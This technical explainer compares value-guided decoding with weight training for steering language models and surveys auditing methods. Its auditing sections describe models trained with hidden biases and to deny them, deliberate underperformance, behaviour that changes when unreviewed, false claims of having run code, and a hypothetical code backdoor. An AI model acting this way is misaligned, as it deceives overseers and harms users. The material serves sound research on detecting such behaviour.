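Developers prefer to change the weights partly because training uses compute once, while guidance uses extra compute on every token served. As a rough example, suppose an 8-billion-parameter model uses 8 units of compute to generate a token and about 24 to train on it. Policy training on a billion generated tokens then takes 32 billion units. Guidance from a 1-billion-parameter value network with 20 candidates adds 20 units per token, so it uses more compute than policy training after 1.6 billion tokens, or 3.2 million answers of 500 tokens each. A popular service could generate that many answers in a few days. The estimate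 leaves out the compute needed to score answers and train the value network.

Users also have to wait longer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ARGS averaged 29.5 seconds per answer with 10 candidates per token and 54.7 seconds with 20, but the extra candidates didn't improve the reward.

Guidance makes more sense when a model serves few users or its weights aren't available. Han and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value network to steer GPT-3.5, which they could access only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned the five most likely tokens at each step, and the value network helped choose among them. On a task that required calls to a home-search tool, guidance raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt included an example, and from 17.4% to 27.9% when it didn't.

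## Can a steering component be swapped, combined or removed?

Developers can easily change the strength of a component that acts during decoding, combine it with others, replace it or remove it, although combining components gives the best policy only under certain conditions. Changes to the weights are harder to adjust after training, but small adapters reduce much of this difficulty because they store the change separately.

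### Changing the strength

With a value function, the steering strength, $1/\beta$, is a setting in the decoding software. Han and colleagues trained one value network on answer length and another on formality, and used them to steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average answer became steadily shorter as they raised $1/\beta$ for the length network. Raising it for the formality network changed a paragraph on data compression from jokes to technical prose. One network works at every strength because it predicts expected values, which don't depend on $\beta$. Soft values do depend on $\beta$, so Q♯ predicts the distribution of rewards and computes the soft value afterwards.

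A tuned model has only the strength it was trained with, but other strengths can be approximated by combining it with its base model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call their method DeRa. If $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy for one value of $\beta$, the best policy for $\beta/\alpha$ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\alpha}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

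Setting $\alpha = 2$ doubles the guidance strength. The formula is exact for whole answers, but DeRa applies it one token at a time, by adding $\alpha$ times the tuned model's logits to $(1-\alpha)$ times the base model's.

Suppose the base model starts with token A or token B equally often. A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while B leads to 1 or 0 with equal chance. The best policy starts with B 61% of the time when $\beta = 0.5$ and 79% of the time when $\beta = 0.25$. Doubling each token's log-ratio from the model tuned at $\beta = 0.5$ gives only 70%, because those log-ratios contain B's soft value at $\beta = 0.5$, which is 0.72, and that value rises to 0.83 at $\beta = 0.25$.

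In experiments, DeRa's results generally agreed with those of retrained models. Liu and colleagues compared the two on summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.2 down to 0.01 and PaLM 2 as the judge. Both sets of results suggested that the original $\beta$ of 0.1 was too cautious. In a separate test on rewriting arguments, the model copied its source and lost coherence at five times the original strength.

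DeRa runs two models, so it doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using it to find a good $\beta$ and then retraining at that value. Averaging the two models' weights takes less compute, but it performed worse.

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) put the adjustable part inside one model. They copy the bottom layer, initially set the copy to pass its input through unchanged, and train only that copy. During generation, the model runs both with and without the new layer, and the software mixes the two sets of logits, which still slows generation. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training the layer with DPO. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on difficult prompts, and the MT-Bench column gives the score out of ten for a follow-up question.

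| Strength $\alpha$ | Arena-Hard, % | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 8.3 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 7.53 |
| 1.0 | 45.1 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 5.94 |
| 2.0 | 50.3 | 5.58 |

A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would choose a setting that damages longer conversations. Stronger steering doesn't always have this effect, since DeRa with a fully tuned model scored 58.0% and 8.28 at $\alpha = 2$. But on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, DeRa at the same setting did much worse than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so a strength that works for one model needs to be tested again on another.

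Zhu and colleagues can also train the mixed distribution into a single model, which removes the extra computation during generation but makes the strength fixed again. They did this for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model in 200 training steps, using a model that another team had trained to reason well with fewer tokens. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the trained model used 37% fewer tokens than the original and solved 41% of AIME 2024 problems, up from 30%.

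### Combining objectives

Most products have to satisfy several goals at once. Mudgal and colleagues found that selecting blocks of text for helpfulness and harmlessness also made answers longer. They added a second scorer that penalised length, with no further training. Answers returned to about their original length, but the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness fell somewhat. Part of the original gain may have come from length, which judges often favour.

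Han and colleagues used Value Augmented Sampling to combine three equally weighted value networks for summaries, one each for faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas and conciseness. This did better than two kinds of policy training, without giving up one quality for another. The first, multi-objective PPO, trains one model on the sum of the three rewards. The second, Rewarded Soup, trains a separate PPO model for each reward and averages the models' parameters.

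The PPO run alternated between rewards. Partway through training, the model balanced them reasonably well, but by the end it had collapsed on one. This team also had trouble stabilising PPO on dialogue, so a better-tuned run might have kept the balance. With separate value networks, the rewards don't compete during training because each network learns from only one.

Extra objectives increase the computation needed for each answer. In the units used earlier, one small value network with 20 candidates brings the total to 28 units per token, and three networks bring it to 68. A single network with three outputs would need little more computation than a network with one, but the developer couldn't retrain one objective independently of the others.

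Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on only one of them. Neurons that promoted one goal often suppressed the other, though the two goals also shared many neurons.

With separate scores, someone has to choose the exchange rate between them. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a limit on average harm. A cost model gives each answer a harm score $c(x,y)$, and decoding uses the net reward

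$$r_\mu(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mu\, c(x,y)$$

where $\mu$ is the price of harm. Their method, LARA, finds the smallest price that meets the limit:

1. The base model writes several answers to each of a small set of prompts.
2. The reward and cost models score the answers.
3. For a trial price, the software weights each answer by $e^{r_\mu/\beta}$ and calculates the average harm.
4. It raises the price if the average is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below.

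The search is simple because average harm never rises as the penalty increases. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a direct answer, with a reward of 1 and a harm score of 1, or a cautious answer, with a reward of 0.4 and no harm. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no penalty, the best policy gives the direct answer 77% of the time. A penalty of about 1.3 per unit of harm reduces this to 20%.

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. When they used the net reward for best-of-$K$, average harm exceeded the limit if the penalty weight on harm was lower than the calculated value. With a higher weight, average harm stayed within the limit, but answers were less helpful. The calculation assumes the best policy for a given $\beta$, while best-of-$K$ picks the answer with the highest score, so the calculated weight may not match the results for every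 $K$. Because the limit applies to average harm, it can also be met even if a few answers are very harmful.

When scored by separate reward and cost models, best-of-$K$ with the calculated harm penalty had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of any method that didn't change the model's weights. Safe-RLHF, which trains the weights under a similar limit, did better still. All the token-by-token methods made Llama less helpful than it was before steering. GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe-RLHF first, but its ratings barely changed when the penalty did. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores, so it may have been rating overall quality in both cases.

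Training can also prepare a model for later adjustment. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write varied answers, some more helpful and some more harmless, so that best-of-4 selection can pick the kind a user wants. The model achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than a conventionally trained one, but only with this selection.

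Tuned policies can also be combined during decoding, by multiplying the base model's probabilities by the ratio from each tuned model. Liu and colleagues note that DeRa extends to several rewards this way. A set of models tuned for one reward each can therefore be recombined without retraining, so Mudgal and colleagues' statement that PPO and DPO must retrain for each new combination applies only to a single tuned model. Combining the models requires running every one in the set.

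*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) switches between tuned models instead of mixing them. At each token, every model proposes a continuation, and the method picks the one with the highest estimated reward minus a KL penalty. This improved average reward by a factor of up to 1.56 over the best earlier decoding method. The method can choose only among the models' proposals, so it needs at least one model that is good at the current part of the task.

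### When separate values add up

Han and colleagues could add their value networks because they predicted expected values. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 \mid s\right] = w_1 V_1^{\text{ref}}(s) + w_2 V_2^{\text{ref}}(s)$$

This holds for any weights and any relationship between the two rewards, as long as both values are defined for answers finished by the same base model. Prediction errors also add up.

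The soft value of a sum of rewards is generally not the sum of their soft values. Suppose an answer can earn two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and the base model starts with token A or token B equally often. After A, the answer earns exactly one of the rewards, with an equal chance of either. After B, it earns both or neither, with equal chance. Individually, each reward has a 50% chance after either token. The table gives the soft values for $\beta = 0.5$.

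| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value of the first reward | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft value of the second reward | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Sum of the two soft values | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Soft value of the total reward | 1.00 | 1.66 |

Both tokens have the same summed value, so the guided model would choose each token half the time. The best policy chooses B about 79% of the time, because $e^{1.66/0.5}$ is about 3.8 times $e^{1/0.5}$.

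The sum of the soft values is too high after A because each one is calculated as if guidance will steer toward its own reward, and no ending earns both. The sum is too low after B because the same ending earns both rewards, so steering toward it incurs the KL penalty once, but the sum subtracts it twice.

For any prefix, the missing correction is

$$V_{1+2}^*(s) - V_1^*(s) - V_2^*(s) = \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta} \mid s\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r_1/\beta} \mid s\right]\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r_2/\beta} \mid s\right]}$$

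The correction is zero when the two rewards are independent given the prefix. In the example, they are independent before the first token, when all four combinations are equally likely, but not after it. Helpfulness and harmlessness are rarely independent on a dangerous request, so a developer can't assume the correction is small for these requests, where it matters most.

Expected values don't solve this problem, even though they add exactly. Their sum is 1 after either token, so expected-value guidance also doesn't favor either token. If it then chooses the ending correctly, its reward minus the KL penalty is 1.33, compared with 1.43 for the best policy. The advantage of expected values is that combining them adds no error beyond the one expected-value guidance already has.

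*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) proves an upper bound on the loss from combining soft values by averaging the Q-functions of separately trained robot policies. The bound depends on how far the policies diverge. In one demonstration, a robot combined two skills to stack Lego blocks while avoiding a tower. In the example with two rewards, the separate policies agree about the first token but disagree after A, where each prefers the ending that earns its own reward.

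Some combinations of soft values are exact. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) identifies a special class of rewards for which this works. One case follows from the definition of the soft value. Since $e^{V^*/\beta}$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, averaging these exponentials for two value functions gives the exact result for the reward

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\left( \tfrac{1}{2} e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta} + \tfrac{1}{2} e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta} \right)$$

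This reward is high if either $r_1$ or $r_2$ is high. It suits a task such as "answer in French or German", but not "be helpful and harmless", which requires both. Haarnoja and colleagues rejected it for robots because a robot should both reach its target and avoid the obstacle.

A developer can also learn the correction. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as the value function of a new problem in which the combined policy replaces the base model. Each combination therefore requires further training. Alternatively, a network like the one in Q♯ could predict the joint distribution of the two rewards, which would give the soft value for any weighting of them, but this would be a single network trained on both rewards.

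### Models behind an API

Many of the strongest models are available only through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Value guidance can still work if the API also returns probabilities for the most likely next tokens, as it did when Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5. However, the steering software has to choose each token and send the lengthened text back to the API, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 requests.

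Access to these probabilities has become less dependable. According to an OpenAI error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support them. Another user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* received them from both models with reasoning turned off, but not when also requesting output in a fixed data format.

Developers who use Google's Gemini models report similar problems. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt could get token probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user writes that token probabilities were available for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the day of the post. Google's newer Interactions API also lacks the settings for requesting them, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen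 "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. These are individual users' reports about particular models and don't establish either company's long-term policy, but they show that a product built on token probabilities can stop working without any change by its developer.

Steering can also work through the prompt. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small open-weight model to write advice for each task. They add the advice to a larger model's prompt, score the larger model's answer, and use that score to train the advisor with GRPO. For difficult tasks, the larger model tries first and the advisor comments on its attempt.

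On a test of US tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time on its own, 52.0% with advice from an untrained advisor and 76.8% with advice from a trained one. The same trained advisor raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set had 25 problems, so GPT-5.2's gain of 18 points amounts to between four and five problems. In a software task with 49 test problems, an advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps from 31.7 to 26.3 without lowering its success rate.

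Advisors are policies trained by policy gradient, but a developer can swap or remove them as easily as a value network. They offer less precise control than a value network because the larger model may not follow the advice and no setting corresponds to $\beta$.

### Adapters and merged weights

A developer with access to the weights can make a policy update removable by storing it as an adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

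$$W' = W + AB$$

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. With rank 1, $A$ is a single column and $B$ a single row, so the adapter has 8,192 weights. Leaving out $AB$ restores the original model. If $AB$ is permanently added to $W$, the model generates text as fast as the original, which is an advantage over value guidance.

Low-rank adapters seem to suit reinforcement learning particularly well. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which these adapters matched full training, even at very low rank. In one, PPO with LoRA equalled or slightly outperformed full training of LLaMA-7B. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a rank-32 adapter on a base model to reproduce the behaviour of that model's RL-trained version. Across four pairs of models, the adapter matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 with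 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, recombines the main patterns already present in each weight matrix. Fixed random matrices determine the possible recombinations, and training adjusts only how much of each to use. Many weight matrices share the same few trained numbers. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

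Supervised tuning may have to store many details of the example answers, relevant or not. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward may need to store less, because the reward gives at most one bit of useful information per answer.

Very small adapters fall short on harder tests. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics tests. The figures for the starting models and for full training come from earlier work by another team.

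| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

With 196 parameters, the first model achieved 87% of the gain from full training, but the second achieved only 29%. The test setup may also explain part of the GSM8K result. In the setup used for the harder tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8%. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The adapters probably bring out abilities that a model mostly has already, so teaching it a new skill may require a larger adapter.

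Small adapters reduce the memory needed for personalisation, so a server can hold ten times as many if each is a tenth of the size. Combining adapters is less predictable than combining expected values. A developer can add several weight differences to the same base model or average several tuned models, as in Rewarded Soup, but there is no general guarantee that the combined model will earn the combined reward. Each change affects the inputs to later layers, so two updates can interfere even if they alter different weights. The leading open-weight developers who distil a group of specialists into one network avoid combining weights, but they need another training run.

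### Replacing and removing components

A developer can replace one expected-value network without retraining the others, since the value of one reward under the base model doesn't depend on which other rewards are in use. If the rules on harmful content change, for example, only the harmlessness network has to be retrained. Iterative Value Refinement lacks this advantage because its networks are trained on the guided model's answers, which depend on every component in use at the time.

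A model trained on a combined reward has no separate part for each goal, so adding a rule usually requires more training. If each goal has its own adapter, the developer can replace just one, provided the others weren't trained on top of it. Moving a component to a different base model is harder, because value functions and adapters depend on the model they were trained with.

Removing a decoding component or a separate adapter restores the base model exactly. If a developer has merged an adapter into 16-bit weights, subtracting it may leave small rounding errors, so restoring a saved copy of the original weights is safest. Without that copy or a record of the change, no simple operation undoes a policy update.

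Easy removal is a disadvantage when the component is there for safety. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run them without the value network or filter the company uses in its own product. Safety training is part of the published weights, but further tuning can weaken it. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that tuning GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model even on ordinary, harmless data could weaken their refusals. An open-weight release therefore can't rely on either protection, while a company that runs the model itself can use both and control whether the separate component stays on.

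In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue for a separate safety module because ordinary training mixes safety signals with everything else a network computes. Their module, SVGT, reads the internal state of a frozen model, estimates whether the text is becoming harmful, and adds five to ten artificial tokens that the model can attend to as it writes. In tests on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, it generally reduced harmful scores by over 70%. SVGT needs access to the model's internal state, so customers of a closed model can't add it themselves.

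Anthropic has used a simpler separate component, Constitutional Classifiers, in its products. In the first version, published in 2025, one classifier checks the prompt and another reads the answer as the model writes it. At each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The output classifier is in effect a value function for harm, used to stop generation instead of choosing tokens. In Anthropic's tests, the system added 23.7% to the computation for running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

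The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, came out in 2026 and works in two stages. A very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a larger classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. Anthropic reports that this takes a fortieth of the computation needed to run a large classifier on every exchange, and that it refuses 0.05% of user traffic. The saving depends on reading one model's activations, so the small classifier can't simply be attached to another model.

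## What can an auditor learn from each?

An auditor of a steered model wants to know what the steering rewards, which parts of an answer it changes, how strongly it acts, and what the model does without it. With a separate value function, the auditor can measure most of this directly. After a policy update, the auditor has to compare the tuned model with the untuned one or run experiments on the tuned model alone.

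### Testing a value function

The decoding software already computes the base model's probabilities and the value of each candidate token, so an auditor can save both at every step. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The base model would begin with "Yes" 80% of the time and "Possibly" 20% of the time. The value network gives these words scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Guidance changes the probabilities to 47% and 53%. From the log, the auditor can see the size of the change, 0.26 nats of KL divergence, and the difference of 0.3 in value that caused it. The auditor can also compare the divergence at each token to find where in the answer guidance changed the probabilities most.

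To check whether a score is accurate, the auditor can stop an answer partway, let the base model finish it many times without guidance, and compare the average reward with the prediction. If the network predicts 0.7 and 40 of 100 completions succeed, the gap of 0.3 is about six standard errors, too large to be chance. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, sample new completions after each paragraph of a solution. The change in the success rate shows whether each paragraph raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer.

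The comparison is fair only if the completions come from the model whose results the network predicts. If an auditor tests controlled decoding but lets the guided model finish the answers, the average will usually be higher than the prediction, even if the network is perfect. Soft values are very sensitive to rare successes, so for a method such as Q♯, an auditor can more easily check the predicted probability of success. The test should also include prefixes from guided answers, where value networks can be least accurate.

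The auditor can also run the same prompts with guidance on and off, and attribute any difference beyond sampling noise to the value function. Suppose the system refuses 12% of 1,000 harmless requests with guidance and 3% without it. Guidance then raises the refusal rate by about nine percentage points, give or take two. A developer can make the same comparison after a policy update, but only with a saved copy of the untuned model.

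An auditor can also give the value network two finished answers and check whether it gives a higher score to the one people preferred. Mudgal and colleagues did this with 1,500 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Scorer | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| Value function, CD-FUDGE | 63.2% | 62.9% |
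| Value function, CD-Q | 62.4% | 63.1% |

The reward model learned from the training pairs, which explains its higher accuracy there. The value functions learned from the reward model's scores and were about eight percentage points less accurate. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the drop. The value functions also trained on Reddit conversations, so a mismatch with the test data may have contributed.

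Mudgal and colleagues call good performance on this test "necessary but not sufficient". A network that can't rank finished answers is unlikely to guide unfinished ones well, but one that passes may still score prefixes inaccurately. The two value functions, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q, were almost equally accurate on preferences, but when the reward was answer length, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's. They think this is why CD-FUDGE did worse at choosing among blocks of text, so an auditor should repeat such checks for each reward.

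Classifier scores from different tasks aren't comparable. Chen and colleagues attach a safety module to a frozen model, and on the two larger base models it separates safe from harmful answers with an AUROC above 90%. This means that a randomly chosen safe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one more than 90% of the time. The result doesn't show that the module is more accurate than controlled decoding's value functions, because telling safe text from harmful text is often easier than choosing between two acceptable answers. The module also predicts a safety label rather than future reward.

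### What these tests leave out

A value network is hard to interpret because it gives a score without a reason. A low score for an opening might reflect a factual error, a rude tone or a prediction that the full response will have a length the reward penalises. The auditor can change one feature of the text at a time and see how the score responds, but this tests only the explanations the auditor thinks of.

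Accurate predictions also don't show that the reward is a good one. If the reward model scores flattery highly, a perfect value network will predict high rewards for flattering openings, and fresh completions will confirm those predictions. The auditor has to examine the reward separately, as with a policy update.

An auditor needs to test the value function, the base model and the two together. Suppose the base model inserts a security flaw into code whenever the prompt names a certain company, and the reward model can't detect the flaw. The value function could pass every test above while the combined system still wrote unsafe code. The base model is also often a chat model that has already been through policy training, and it may have learned aims from that training.

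### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor with access to the untuned model can also get a token-by-token record of a policy update. Under the log-ratio identity, $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the tuned and untuned models is the advantage the tuned model implicitly gives each token. These advantages reflect everything the model learned, including traits that merely accompanied good answers. If the auditor doesn't know $\beta$, the log-ratios show only the relative sizes of the advantages.

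The auditor still has to decide which text to examine. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues for comparing models because people write benchmarks to test for risks they have already thought of. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes simple agents that write their own prompts to find and confirm differences between two models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an improved method using only a language model does about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable features.

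Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for traces of training in text that has nothing to do with it. Their method works as follows:

1. Both models read the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. At each position, the software finds the 100 tokens whose logits training increased most.
3. It counts how often each token appears in these lists and ranks the most frequent ones.

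The logit differences at a position equal the log-ratios plus the same constant for every token, so ranking tokens by either gives the same order. If training taught a model about baking, for example, "cake" may become slightly more probable even in passages about other subjects. The model might never write the word there, but the change still appears in its logits.

Kocher and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. The model had learned false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they prefer chocolate in recipes, and was then trained to hide these biases. One pass over unrelated text produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Spanish and multilingual text also produced words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

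A list of tokens gives the auditor only a topic to investigate. An auditor can't tell from "Kotlin" that the bias is against a particular feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list of biases they already had. Still, in separate tests on models with known training subjects, an agent built on GPT-5 identified the subject more accurately with these tokens than with output from an earlier method that compares internal activations. The advantage remained when two-thirds of the training text was unrelated to the subject. Diff Mining requires the untuned model and a shared vocabulary, but not access to either model's internal state.

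An auditor with access to the weights from before and after training can compare them directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the dominant pattern in each matrix of weight changes, to isolate behaviour that training added. This fits the earlier finding by Cai and colleagues that the dominant pattern accounts for most of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

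### Measuring rare failures

If a model fails once in 100,000 answers, a test with 2,000 answers will almost certainly find no failures. An auditor could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. Amplifying the difference between a tuned model and its base model can make such failures common enough to study. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced this approach in 2025.

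Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use it to estimate how often a particular failure occurs. They sample from $\pi_\alpha$, the same token-by-token mixture of a tuned model and its base model that DeRa uses to adjust guidance strength. The tuned model corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ and the base model to $\alpha = 0$. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the training and continues past the base model. (Reichherzer and colleagues write $\alpha$ with the opposite sign.)

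In one example, Qwen3-8B was trained to write code that compares passwords and other secrets in the same amount of time whatever the input. A completion fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose timing can leak information. The method first tries several values of $\alpha$ and uses KL divergence, which needs no labels, to choose one where failures should be common but not near-universal. At $\alpha = -4.5$, 124 of 1,024 completions failed.

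The next step is to estimate how fast the failure rate $P(\alpha)$ falls as $\alpha$ moves back towards the tuned model. The slope of its logarithm is an average over the failing completions alone:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log \pi_\alpha(y \mid x)\;\middle|\; y \text{ fails}\right]$$

The software can calculate each term from the two models' token probabilities, so one batch gives both the failure rate and its slope. ALE assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line. The tuned model is 5.5 units from $\alpha = -4.5$, so if the logarithm fell by 1.5 per unit, its estimated failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 2.3.

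Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, which can take hundreds of thousands of completions when failures are rare. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the counts. The largest errors were an overestimate by a factor of five and an underestimate by a factor of eight, both on longer pieces of code.

They also tried reweighting the same failures by their probability under the target model, which doesn't assume a straight line. This worked well on short expressions. On one longer task, the estimate was almost 80 times too low because the amplified model didn't produce the kinds of failure that occurred in the target model.

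In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri similarly mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version. Both methods estimate the rate of a failure that the auditor has already defined. ALE also needs the full token probabilities of both models, and Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3-8B with short programming tasks.

### Finding hidden behaviour

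An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder task. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to measure how hard it is. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. Further training then taught all of them not to admit the behaviour.

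An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and most configurations added one other tool. The table gives success rates for some of these configurations.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
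| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty made some models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

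Success also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, but 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. For that second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. None of the configurations gave the agent the untuned model, so the benchmark doesn't show how much comparing the model before and after tuning would have helped.

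Human teams have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise. In another exercise that year, auditors had to identify which models deliberately underperformed and on which tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a suspected behaviour by measuring how easily a model learns it. They train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need fewer trainable weights to learn to show it everywhere than a model that doesn't.

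Neither model learns the behaviour when too few weights are trained, and both learn it when too many are. Kane and colleagues therefore try training several shares of the weights and divide each score by the score from training all the available weights.

They first trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, each of which showed a bad behaviour only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard attacks couldn't distinguish these models from controls without the behaviour. Training 5% of the weights separated all five pairs. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples related to the hidden behaviour but not exactly matching it. The researchers had chosen models in which the behaviour was clearly present, so these may be easier cases.

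The auditor doesn't need the untuned model, because they can compare different behaviours in one model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adapter weights on examples of this produced 64% of the effect of training them all. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. The auditor still has to suspect the behaviour and be able to train a copy of the model. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

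### What did the model learn to seek?

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose the grader, the automated process that scores answers during training, rewards what users want. A model that tries to please users then behaves just like one that tries to please the grader, and their log-ratios on those answers would be the same too. To tell them apart, the auditor has to change what each model believes about the grader.

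In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents state that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is sensitive to what it believes is rewarded.

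The opposing preferences are necessary because, in early tests with documents about only one party, models sometimes inferred that others wanted the same thing. A model that learned only of the grader's preference might therefore adopt it to please the user.

For a feature $f$, such as single quotation marks, the researchers compare how often the two copies use it:

$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\, R(\text{grader wants } f) - \mathrm{logit}\, R(\text{user wants } f)$$

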